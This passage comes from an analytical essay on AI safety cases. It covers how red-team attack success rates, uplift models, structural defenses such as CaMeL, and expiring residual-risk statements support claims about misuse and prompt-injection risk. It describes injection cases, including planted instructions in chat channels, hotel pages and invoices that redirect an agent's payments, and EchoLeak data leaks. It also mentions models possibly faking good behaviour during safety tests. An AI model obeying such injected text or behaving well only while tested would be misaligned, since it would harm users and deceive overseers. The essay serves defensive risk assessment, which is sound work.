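C2 depends on the further claims that the developer will correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise, that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, and that this estimate is currently below the threshold. To support the claim about the tests, the developer has to show that the test requests are representative, that the tested defenses are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

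A red team provides only part of this evidence. Experts judge whether other pathways matter, whether the requests are representative, whether the model's assumptions are cautious and what most of its parameters should be. If they all overlook the same thing, that could affect several claims.

Some of the evidence also needs renewing. One reason Clymer and colleagues gave for trusting the model's behavior in tests was that language models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. They wrote that in May 2025, and the developer of a late-2026 model would have to check whether it still holds.

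The support for C3 is even weaker. It consists of the developer's commitments and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the defenses. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers or the bans, so a real safety case would need evidence about the developer's security.

### Three response policies

The developer commits to three policies. It tests the assistant before release and deploys it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing during deployment, giving the red team months to search for jailbreaks wherever attackers would. And if the developer predicts from a test that risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the defenses within one month or restricts access to the assistant. The AI Security Institute emphasizes the continuing tests because the number of people trying to evade the defenses will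 grow after release.

Clymer and colleagues are inconsistent about when the month begins. In their summary of the case, it begins when the developer sees the risk increasing *towards* the threshold. In the full version, it begins when the developer identifies a risk *above* the threshold, which would allow a month of unacceptable risk. A developer should use the summary's definition.

To find out whether a month is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the defenses useless. The simulated novices start their attempts at random times. Until the jailbreak appears, each novice's chance of success grows as it would with the defended assistant. After that, it continues from the level already reached but grows as it would with the undefended assistant. (The printed pseudo-code appears to count the earlier progress twice, which would make the result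 more cautious.) With their settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response leaves a two-month margin.

The risk rises slowly because an attempt that ends a week after the jailbreak has had only one week of unimpeded help. The risk rises slowly in the worked example too. The table gives the number of successes per year implied by the attempts ending at each point in time, if nobody fixes the jailbreak.

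| Weeks since the jailbreak | Successes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 |

If the threshold were 1.5 successes a year, the rate would exceed it after 15 weeks. A developer who restored the defenses after four weeks would do so while the rate was still below 1 a year.

But this works only if the developer finds out about the jailbreak quickly. If a small group used it privately for 12 weeks before the developer noticed, a fix four weeks later would come too late. Clymer and colleagues say in a footnote that the month should include the time needed to notice the problem, but their claim counts the month from when the developer identifies the risk. The bounty program and the searches for published jailbreaks should shorten the time to notice, but they can do little to reveal a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret.

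A fix also can't take back answers that attackers already have. In the model, a novice asks a fixed number of questions a day and gains nothing from asking more. But with a working jailbreak, someone could ask several months' worth of questions in a weekend and save the answers. Novices often don't know what to ask until something goes wrong, which may limit how much this helps them, but the developer should still ask the experts how much of the project a novice could plan in advance.

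Speed matters even more for harms that take days instead of months. If every attempt in the example lasted one week, the risk would reach its new level after a week, when the developer still had three weeks to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They consider projects that require many interactions with an assistant over days or weeks, and some of their evidence concerns pathogen development. Their argument applies much better to a slow biological project than to a cyberattack that an AI agent could carry out in an afternoon.

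### Where the assumptions could fail

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious. Some assumptions are easier to make cautious than others.

The restriction to novices could leave out much of the risk. Suppose one skilled group makes an attempt each year, and the assistant raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. This adds 0.2 successes a year, as much as all 100 novices add in the cautious version of the example. C1 excludes such groups with the claim that the assistant can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. That may be true if skilled groups already know everything the assistant could tell them, but the claim becomes harder to defend as models surpass human experts.

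The model also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, though a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. A widely publicized jailbreak could also encourage them, but the simulation assumes it doesn't. If news of a jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, the example would have 6 successes a year instead of 3.

Time is the only barrier in the model, so the estimate of risk can be too low or too high. An assistant might help an attacker cause more damage per success, which would raise *D*, and leaving this out would understate the risk. The hypothetical developer also reports the worst users to the police, and fear of arrest might deter people who have plenty of time, so leaving out this deterrent errs on the side of caution.

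Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, but a shared jailbreak raises everyone's chance of success at once. If there is a 10% chance that a universal jailbreak remains fully effective all year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75.

Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an undefended assistant, and only spend longer on each. Real attackers would change their requests. They could shorten the delay by getting easy answers elsewhere and saving their jailbreaks for the steps where the assistant helps most. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines misuse spread over many queries that each look harmless, which a developer may find hard to detect. The red team can partly cover this possibility because its members may word and divide requests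 as they like, but only if one of them thinks of the method that attackers will use.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is usually better than having no model, but advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on its details. Choosing cautious values for every input only partly helps, because multiplying many of them may lead a developer to raise false alarms and restrict a harmless assistant. They also expect the method to work badly when a few answers are enough to cause great damage, or when there are so many routes to harm that no set of requests can easily represent them all.

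One strength of the model is that it can include measures outside the AI system, which don't affect an ASR. For example, if a country fixes weaknesses in its power grid, attempts to break in are less likely to succeed with or without an assistant, and a developer can enter the lower probability directly.

### Better scores and safer deployments

Wu, Zhang and Yu (2026) argue that a better score on a local test does not justify a stronger claim about a deployment. One successful attack proves that harmful help is still available, but showing that little of it remains requires evidence about the whole system.

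Suppose a developer improves its classifier, which raises the delay in its own app from 20 weeks to 40. If a partner company offers the same model without identity checks, and a jailbreak there takes two weeks to find, attackers will use the partner's version. The expected number of successes will be at least 2.3 a year both before and after the improvement. The test result is accurate for the developer's app, but attackers don't need to use that app.

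GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds a similar gap in current practice. Most evaluations concentrate on model-level defenses and don't cover others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends that developers assess their defenses separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different defenses on different platforms or for different customer groups.

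The objection holds for a score reported on its own, but it applies less to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who use the red team's results as one input and try to supply the rest. They test the bans separately, require the tested defenses to be no stronger than the deployed ones, and make a claim about other pathways. However, the developer in their case is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a real company could support every input with good evidence. In the worked example, a better estimate of how long attackers persist would be more useful than another decimal place in the ASR.

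There may also be a limit to what a defense can achieve by examining conversations. A model has to decide whether to answer before anyone knows what the user will do with the answer. The same answer might help an authorized professional or an attacker, and an attacker can imitate the professional's request and earlier messages. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* derives a lower bound on the help attackers can get in the worst case when they can copy all the evidence of a harmless purpose. A developer then has to give up some usefulness, reliability or openness.

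The same work finds that trusted credentials can help because they provide evidence that is hard to copy. A developer might therefore let only verified researchers ask certain biology questions. GovAI also recommends such programs, as long as the developer adds oversight to make up for any restrictions it relaxes. A red team with verified accounts would probably get dangerous answers more often, so the measured ASR could rise even as the risk from novices fell.

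## When a lower success rate is enough

A developer who has estimated the remaining risk still has to show that it is acceptable (premise 5). An expected 0.2 successful attacks a year would hardly matter if a successful attack produced a rude poem, but would be far too many if one started an epidemic.

### Three standards for acceptable risk

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success does harm *D* on average. The expected harm per year is

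*R* = *N* × *p* × *D*.

An absolute standard sets a limit on *R*, or on the chance of some terrible event. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets such limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The highest tolerable yearly chance of death is about 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. For a major industrial site, the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as very low. HSE still relies on this framework, but it calls the figures guidelines and applies the limit for multiple deaths directly only to industrial sites. An AI developer can therefore adopt HSE's method more safely than its figures.

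A baseline standard compares *R* with the harm that would occur without the system, or with the harm from whatever the system replaces. Uplift is one such comparison. Similarly, a bank might accept a payment agent that loses no more to fraud than its human clerks do.

When a risk is below HSE's upper limit but not very low, an operator has to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 court judgment, this means adopting every safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so an operator may have to adopt a measure even if its cost exceeds its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not. Inspectors usually just compare an operator's measures with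 established good practice. If a new technology has no established good practice, the operator has to weigh risk against cost directly.

A defense that makes attacks succeed 90% less often doesn't meet any of these standards by itself, because the percentage leaves out where the risk started:

- If the undefended system had a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing an event that kills 50 people, the defense reduces it to 1 in 100. That is still 50 times HSE's limit.
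- If the bank's clerks make 5 fraudulent payments a year and an undefended agent would make 200, the defended agent makes 20, four times as many as the clerks.
- If the email assistant never needs to send email, withholding that permission costs almost nothing. A classifier that stops 90% of injections then leaves a risk that the developer could easily have removed, so the risk is not ALARP.

The gain may not last either. If the product attracts ten times as many attackers next year, *R* returns to where it was.

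### Relying only on structural defenses

Some security engineers give defenses that only lower attack success rates no credit when an attacker can choose the input, which is why Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this view into the design principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

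| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
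| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a malicious document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before it reads untrusted text | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
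| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step, such as the choice of database query |

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) combines the dual-LLM and code patterns with rules about where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

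1. A "privileged" model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the channel's text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the program sends anything, a policy written in ordinary code checks the action, the address and the labels, and allows or blocks the message.

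If someone posts an instruction in the channel to delete the user's calendar, nothing happens, because the program has no deletion step and the model that read the instruction can't act. But someone could also post a false address for Bob. The policy can use the labels to block messages to any address that strangers could have edited. It will then also block messages to Bob's correct address if it came from the same channel, unless the user confirms it.

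Structural defenses make agents less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reported a much larger loss with 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defense, and used over three times as many tokens. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. Larger models would presumably do better, but they still have to run the extra steps. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that the median task took about 2.8 times the usual input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens.

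The loss in task completion depends heavily on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies enforced by the same software on top of AgentDojo's built-in defense. Both kept the attack success rate below 1%, but the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one and 33.2% under the other. With the built-in defense alone, it completed 83.7%. With a newer policy engine, described in *Sapien* (2026), the agent completed only 1 to 5 fewer tasks out of 97.

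A defense that enforces a policy also depends on the policy being right. Progent has a language model write rules about which tools an agent may use, and ordinary code enforces them. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent's developers reduced the ASR from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, with little loss of usefulness. But when Xu and colleagues had their open models write the rules, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The code enforced the rules correctly, but some of the rules were bad. A developer who calls such a defense structural in a safety case therefore has to show that the rules are right. If a model writes them for each task, the developer also has to measure the probability that they are wrong.

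Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, uses ordinary code instead of model-written rules to determine from the tool descriptions which details matter, such as a recipient or an amount. It blocks any action where the user's request doesn't contain those details. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the attacks were static, so this result is weaker evidence than the design, which prevents injected text from adding any action. CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, and it doesn't restrict what the agent writes in a message or tells the user.

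Defenses often fail to stop attacks that work through content. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy gateway that blocked 99% of attackers' goals in banking tasks but only 66% in travel tasks, where an attacker might only want the agent to write a hotel review. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the hard cases include a user who tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document. If an attacker has edited the document to demand a payment, the agent can pay the attacker while doing what the user asked. Four independently designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, so the problem looks like a limit of the approach.

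The structure-only view has a bigger problem with harm that consists entirely of text. A developer can take away an assistant's permission to send email, but a chatbot has to be able to answer. If the answer itself is dangerous, the only comparable measures are to remove the knowledge from the model or restrict who can use the model. Current methods for removing knowledge are incomplete and make models worse, as ARI notes. Applied consistently, the view would therefore rule out public release of any model with dangerous knowledge. That is defensible for knowledge of biological weapons, but the same reasoning would also rule out a chatbot that users might trick into swearing.

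Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a more moderate position. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Database engineers can stop SQL injection by keeping instructions and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish between the two, so developers may never be able to fix prompt injection in the same way.

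David C recommends starting with ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. An assistant that reads a stranger's email should have only the access that the developer would give the stranger. After that, developers should make injections harder and watch for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. Some risk will remain, and if that risk is unacceptable, a language model may not suit the job. The NCSC therefore treats defenses that lower attack success rates as useful, but only for reducing the risk that remains after the design has limited what the system can do.

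### Counting every measured reduction

The opposite view is that any measured fall in the ASR reduces risk, because halving *p* halves *R* if *N* and *D* stay the same. No security measure is perfect, and people still fit locks that a burglar could pick. Without credit for imperfect defenses, developers would also have no reason to install a detector that stops most copied attacks, even though the ALARP rule would usually require such a cheap measure.

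ARI supports the case for layered defenses by calculating that if five layers each stop 90% of attacks, only 0.001% get past all five. ARI states that this assumes the layers fail independently. A developer would need to test that assumption before using the 0.001% figure in a safety case.

*N* and *D* often change too. A company whose agent does better in security tests will probably let it do more. Suppose a classifier cuts successful injections by 90%, and the company responds by raising the agent's spending limit from $50 to $1,000. If thieves take the full amount each time, the expected loss doubles.

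A developer can also lower the ASR by blocking more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* reports on a policy system that, at its strictest setting, prevented 99.91% of attacks but wrongly denied 89.91% of legitimate requests. The setting its developers chose prevented 74.57% of attacks and wrongly denied 4.68% of legitimate requests. Customers would probably switch off the strict version or stop using the agent.

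Every reduction in attack success rate counts in favor of installing a defense, because the developer is choosing between the same system with and without it. When deciding whether to release the system, the developer instead compares its remaining risk with the limit on acceptable risk. A developer could therefore be right to add a detector that stops a third of attacks and also right not to release the product.

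### Counting what survives a determined attacker

A position between these two is to credit a defense with the reduction in attack success that remains after competent adaptive attacks, but only if each successful attack does limited harm or the harm develops slowly enough for someone to stop it. This condition is needed because nobody can prove that a red team found the best attack, so the operator has to be able to cope with a better one.

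A defense survives testing only until a better attacker arrives, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking twelve defenses. Someone who trusts only structural defenses will raise this as an objection, but it matters less if the loss is small and the operator can repair the defense. Developers may object that this position withholds credit in cases of catastrophic misuse, where they most want it, but they can still get some credit for delay. A weapons project that takes months gives a developer time to find and close a jailbreak, and the one-month response by Clymer and colleagues rests on this argument.

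The leading developers' criteria are closest to this middle position, although they are vague about how much harm may remain. ARI recounts that Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 because Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required defenses robust to persistent attempts at misuse, red-teaming by realistic attackers, and rapid fixes for new jailbreaks.

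OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires defenses that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can argue that refusals are robust, that monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Google requires a safety case, and it uses a baseline argument when it considers whether other public models already offer the same capability.

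None of these criteria sets a maximum for ASR or expected harm. That doesn't necessarily make them inadequate, since HSE says that its numerical limits "rarely bite" and that public concern often matters far more in deciding what is unacceptable. But HSE is an independent regulator, while the AI companies judge for themselves whether they have done enough. If a company doesn't publish a limit, outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing.

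### Four cases

The positions give different answers in different settings. The table contains rough judgments about four systems, each with ordinary defenses in place.

| | Abusive text from a chatbot | Read-only customer-service agent | Browsing agent that can make payments | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a success | Usually low | Low, unless it leaks private data | Up to whatever the agent can spend | Possibly thousands of deaths |
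| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | A leak is irreversible | Sometimes, through a refund | Irreversible |
| Number of attempts | Very large | Large | Very large, since any web page could contain one | Probably small |
| Chance of detecting and stopping it | Good for repeated abuse | Good for odd replies, poor for a single leak | Fair, if the user or bank notices | Uncertain |
| Attacker's persistence | Mostly low | Mostly low | High, because theft pays | Possibly very high |

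**Abusive text.** Suppose users make a million attempts a month to get a chatbot to insult someone, and a defense cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%. Insults fall from 50,000 to 5,000 a month. A determined user can still get one, but could write one without the chatbot in less time, so the chatbot provides very little uplift. The average attack success rate on circulating jailbreaks is therefore close to the right measure, and a low rate is enough. It is not enough when someone uses the chatbot to send one victim thousands of messages, but the developer can prevent most of this by limiting how much each account can generate.

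Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot. If it can't change orders, and ordinary software only lets it read the logged-in customer's records, a jailbreak can't reveal anyone else's purchases. The main remaining risk is a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the bot to say something embarrassing and posts it online. The shop could add a classifier that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, though a user can get around it by adding a question about sofas. Lowering the attack success rate is enough for this risk because the shop can tolerate occasional embarrassment.

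Even a read-only agent can leak secrets if it can see them and has a way to send them out, such as by displaying an image from an address the attacker controls. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability found in Microsoft Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak private data without the user doing anything. Since nobody can undo a leak, the operator should structurally block the routes for leaking data instead of relying on a classifier to catch each attempt.

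In a public contest cited in *Bounded Agents* (2026), the success rate of prompt injections ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 leading models, over 272,000 attacks. Suppose a million customers use browsing agents that can make payments, each agent visits one malicious page a year, and a successful theft takes $200. At a 0.5% success rate, thieves would succeed 5,000 times and take $1 million a year, compared with $17 million at 8.5%. Even $1 million may be an underestimate, because thieves would reuse the attacks that worked. Better prompting probably won't solve this. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that no prompting-based defense fully removed the risk in financial tasks.

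A full structural defense is hard to build for a browser. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click on what they see on a screen. A planner that never sees the screen writes a program with branches for everything it expects, such as a cookie notice. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could show the agent a fake cookie notice and get it to click on a malicious link. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click could do anything, so the researchers conclude that the remaining defenses will "necessarily be probabilistic".

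But a payment has a much clearer meaning than a click. The bank can enforce a spending cap and a list of approved payees, whatever happens in the browser. With a cap of $20 per page visited, the yearly loss at an ASR of 8.5% falls from $17 million to at most $1.7 million. The bank could ask the customer to confirm anything larger, showing the real payee and amount, but it shouldn't ask too often. In Anthropic's study, people who approved every command by hand missed most of the dangerous ones.

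An attacker could still influence purchases within these limits, for example with a hotel description that tells the agent to book the most expensive suite. A low adaptive ASR and a refund policy may be enough for that remaining risk, though they would not be enough for an agent with unrestricted access to a customer's savings.

**Help with biological weapons.** The worked example of uplift has 100 attempts a year. If a successful attempt would kill at least 50 people, staying within HSE's limit for an industrial site, 1 in 5,000 a year, would require the average chance of success per attempt to be less than 1 in 500,000. The jailbreak is only one part of an attempt, but showing that even this part succeeds so rarely would take about 1.5 million independent trials without a successful jailbreak. Most of the support for a claim that whole attempts stay below the limit therefore has to come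 from elsewhere, such as evidence that the laboratory work is too hard for nearly everyone who would try.

Someone who credits only structural defenses would limit this help to vetted researchers. A 90% cut in successful jailbreaks might be real progress, as people who count every reduction would argue, but the remaining risk could still be thousands of times too high. Under the middle position, the developer gets credit for how much the defenses slow adaptive red-teamers, provided monitoring can find a jailbreak before attackers get much use out of it. The developer would also need evidence about attackers who keep their jailbreaks secret.

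### Conditions for relying on a lower rate

Attackers who find a working attack reuse it until somebody stops them. Suppose they find a new one *f* times a year, use it successfully *n* times a day for *t* days, and do harm *d* each time. The expected harm per year is then

*H* = *f* × *n* × *t* × *d*.

A rate-lowering defense reduces *f* or *n*. Monitoring and repair reduce *t*, and structural limits such as a spending cap reduce *d*. For the payment agent, if *f* is 4, *n* is 500, *t* is 10 and *d* is $200, the expected loss is $4 million. If the bank detects thefts within a day and caps each at $20, the expected loss falls to $40,000.

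Suppose attackers find working attacks ten times as often as the red team estimated. The loss rises to $400,000 with the cap and monitoring, and to $40 million without them. If the bank can tolerate losing $500,000 a year, it can rely on the red team's estimate with the cap and monitoring in place, because even a tenfold error would keep the loss within that limit.

A developer can therefore rely on a lower success rate when three conditions hold:

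- **The operator could bear a complete failure of the defense.** If every attack started working today, the harm done before the operator noticed and stopped it would stay below the upper limit. The developer needs evidence for the detection time and the cap as well, since the argument depends on them.
- **The expected harm is acceptable on pessimistic inputs.** The developer uses the upper bound from adaptive tests, the number of attempts expected in use, and an allowance for attackers who share what they find. The result meets an absolute limit or compares well with the baseline.
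- **No reasonably practicable measure would remove much of the remaining risk.** The developer should look first for permissions that the system doesn't need.

A developer whose system fails the first condition needs other evidence that a complete failure is extremely unlikely, and an attack success rate can't provide it. For a public model that could help with biological weapons, the developer would have to show that attackers gain little from a jailbreak before the developer fixes it, or restrict the dangerous help to people it has vetted.

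## How to state residual risk

Premise 6 is that the conclusion stays true after release, which depends partly on how the developer words the conclusion. If the developer states how much risk remains, from which attackers and until when, other people can check the claim and the developer can withdraw it. "The system is safe" has no end date, and it isn't clear what evidence would count against it.

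Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices for 2,000 small businesses. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, and an attacker can hide instructions in one to make the agent send money to the attacker's account. The company adds a filter to catch these injections and tests it with one attempt at each of a fixed set of old ones. The ASR falls from 40% to 2%. The company could then publish this sentence:

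> Our filter reduces the ASR of prompt injections by 95%.

That is accurate, but very little follows from it. After more testing, the company could publish this statement instead:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm and deployment | An attacker may trick the agent into paying them. This statement covers version 3 of the agent in our own app. It does not cover partners' apps. |
| Attackers | Six professional red-teamers spent 40 hours each. They knew how the filter works and had their own copies of the agent. We did not test attackers who control a customer's account. |
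| Success by number of attempts | On 300 independent test invoices, the red-teamers got a payment on 2% within 1 attempt, 8% within 10 and 15% within 100. The 95% upper bounds are 4%, 11% and 19%. |
| Cost to attack | The fastest red-teamer found a working attack in 9 hours. Sending it again costs almost nothing. |
| Known attacks not yet fixed | Two, both on scanned invoices. We expect to fix them by March 15. |
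| Correlation | We assume that an attack that works on one customer works on all of them. |
| Detection and response | In each of 20 weekday drills, our staff noticed a planted attack and stopped payments to new accounts within two days. Ordinary software limits those payments to $50,000 a day across all customers, so a complete failure of the filter would cost up to $100,000. |
| Doubts and answers | The red-teamers may have missed a better attack, but the payment limit does not depend on the filter. Staff may respond more slowly at weekends, so the agent pays no new accounts then. |
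| Expiry | June 30, 2027. Earlier if we change the model, the filter or the payment limit, if a drill takes more than two days, or if anyone shows us an attack that works on more than 19% of the test invoices within 100 attempts. The agent will then ask a person to approve every payment to a new account. |

### What the longer statement adds

A reader can't tell from the one-sentence version what a successful attack does or which customers the filter protects. A business that uses the agent through a partner's app would assume that the 95% applied to it. Protection also varies in real products. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

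Residual risk can also come from users who are exempt from a defense. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous biology. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, as did government users with security clearances. These users are vetted, but a claim about how often the classifiers stop attackers doesn't cover them.

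The 95% also comes from old injections that nobody had adapted to the filter. Readers need to know who attacked the system and what resources they had. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports this better. Anthropic's automated attackers had 400 turns to get Claude Fable 5 to carry out cyberattack tasks, and could rewind the conversation when a defense blocked them. The ASR was 5.4%, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real use, so readers know not to apply the figure to a serious intrusion.

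A developer should also say which attackers it couldn't simulate. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic acknowledges that it may later have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current methods can simulate.

A fall from 1% to 0.05% would also be a 95% reduction, and that figure covers only one attempt. Red-teamers with 100 attempts got a payment on 15% of the test invoices. OpenAI reported one result for GPT-6 Astra in nearly this form. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers using a benchmark of 1,810 prompt injections would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

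Confidence intervals are easily dropped when a result is repeated in another document. In the Astra system card, OpenAI gives a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the share of cyber jailbreaks that the model refused. The attack success rate could therefore be as low as 5.6% or as high as 11.6%, about twice as much. In the launch announcement, OpenAI gave only the point estimate of 91.5% refused.

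The effort an attack takes shows whether the defense deters anyone. For the invoice agent it probably doesn't, because nine hours of work could earn a thief up to $50,000 on the first day. OpenAI reports using about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of Astra's automated red teaming. The attackers could also read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find. They found some new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defenses against them. But the card doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or how much effort each one took to find.

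A company will probably be most reluctant to publish the attacks that still work. But if it disclosed the problem, a customer who receives many scanned invoices could have a person check them until March. For Fable 5, SC Media reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal ones. That count is useful, but it would be more useful if it included when Anthropic fixed each of the two.

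Counting known attacks also requires some agreement about what qualifies as one. Anthropic proposed its severity scale because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Kovacs reported that, in the dispute over the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a report about its own product.

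The assumption about correlation keeps readers from treating 2,000 customers as 2,000 independent chances. If the company had assumed independence, it could have argued that a theft from all of them at once was practically impossible. Developers try to reduce correlation between layers, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. Separate training is sensible, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the layers fail together.

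A reader can estimate the harm from the detection time and the payment limit, but not from the 95% alone. If attackers found a new working attack every three months and took the full $100,000 each time, they would steal $400,000 a year. The company can compare that with its limit for acceptable losses.

The drills matter because the company knows how many attacks it planted. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. These cases are good evidence that its monitoring catches real attackers, but they can't show what share it catches, because nobody knows how many it missed. Drills are limited too, since even after 20 successes in 20 drills, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a late response is about 14%.

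A developer should also test how soon it would notice that a defense was off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic listed the classifiers among its protections in its February 2026 risk report. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, but the case shows that a developer can believe a defense is on everywhere when it isn't.

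Finally, the longer statement includes reasons to doubt it, so that readers who disagree know where the argument is weakest. Anthropic did this well in one part of the February report. It expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it concentrated on jailbreaks that keep working across many questions. It then acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session. It responded that the classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, and that many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. It described its testing of whether jailbreaks worsen answers as limited, and said it was less confident about this scenario.

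### Why the claim has to expire

The invoice company measured what six people could achieve in 240 hours. By June, attackers will have had months, and they can learn from each other. An attack that one thief knew about in January could be on a public forum by March. The company will probably have updated the model too, and an update that improves the agent's bookkeeping could make it more vulnerable to injections. The original test results won't reflect these changes, so a claim that was correct when the company made it can become false.

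More testing before release can't fully solve this. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an adversary who leaves the system's behavior unchanged until the developer certifies it, and attacks only afterwards. The tests then look exactly as they would if there were no adversary. Suppose the developer certifies an unattacked system with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and then lets it run *H* times without checking. If the attack raises the chance of a harmful event in each run from *p* to *v*, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

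*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ).

With 1,000 unchecked runs, *v* = 15%, *p* = 0 and γ = 5%, that is about 140 events. A stricter test doesn't change the number if it still passes unattacked systems as often. A certificate based on observed behavior therefore can't limit what an adversary does once observation ends. The developer has to keep observing the system after release and be able to revoke the certificate. The adversary needs to know when the system has been certified and to keep access afterwards, but a product launch is public and anyone can open an account.

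The statement about the invoice agent has an expiry date to cover gradual changes that nobody notices, and a list of events to cover sudden ones. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes developments that can change what a test needs to cover, including a developer letting customers fine-tune the model and outsiders discovering new ways around its safeguards.

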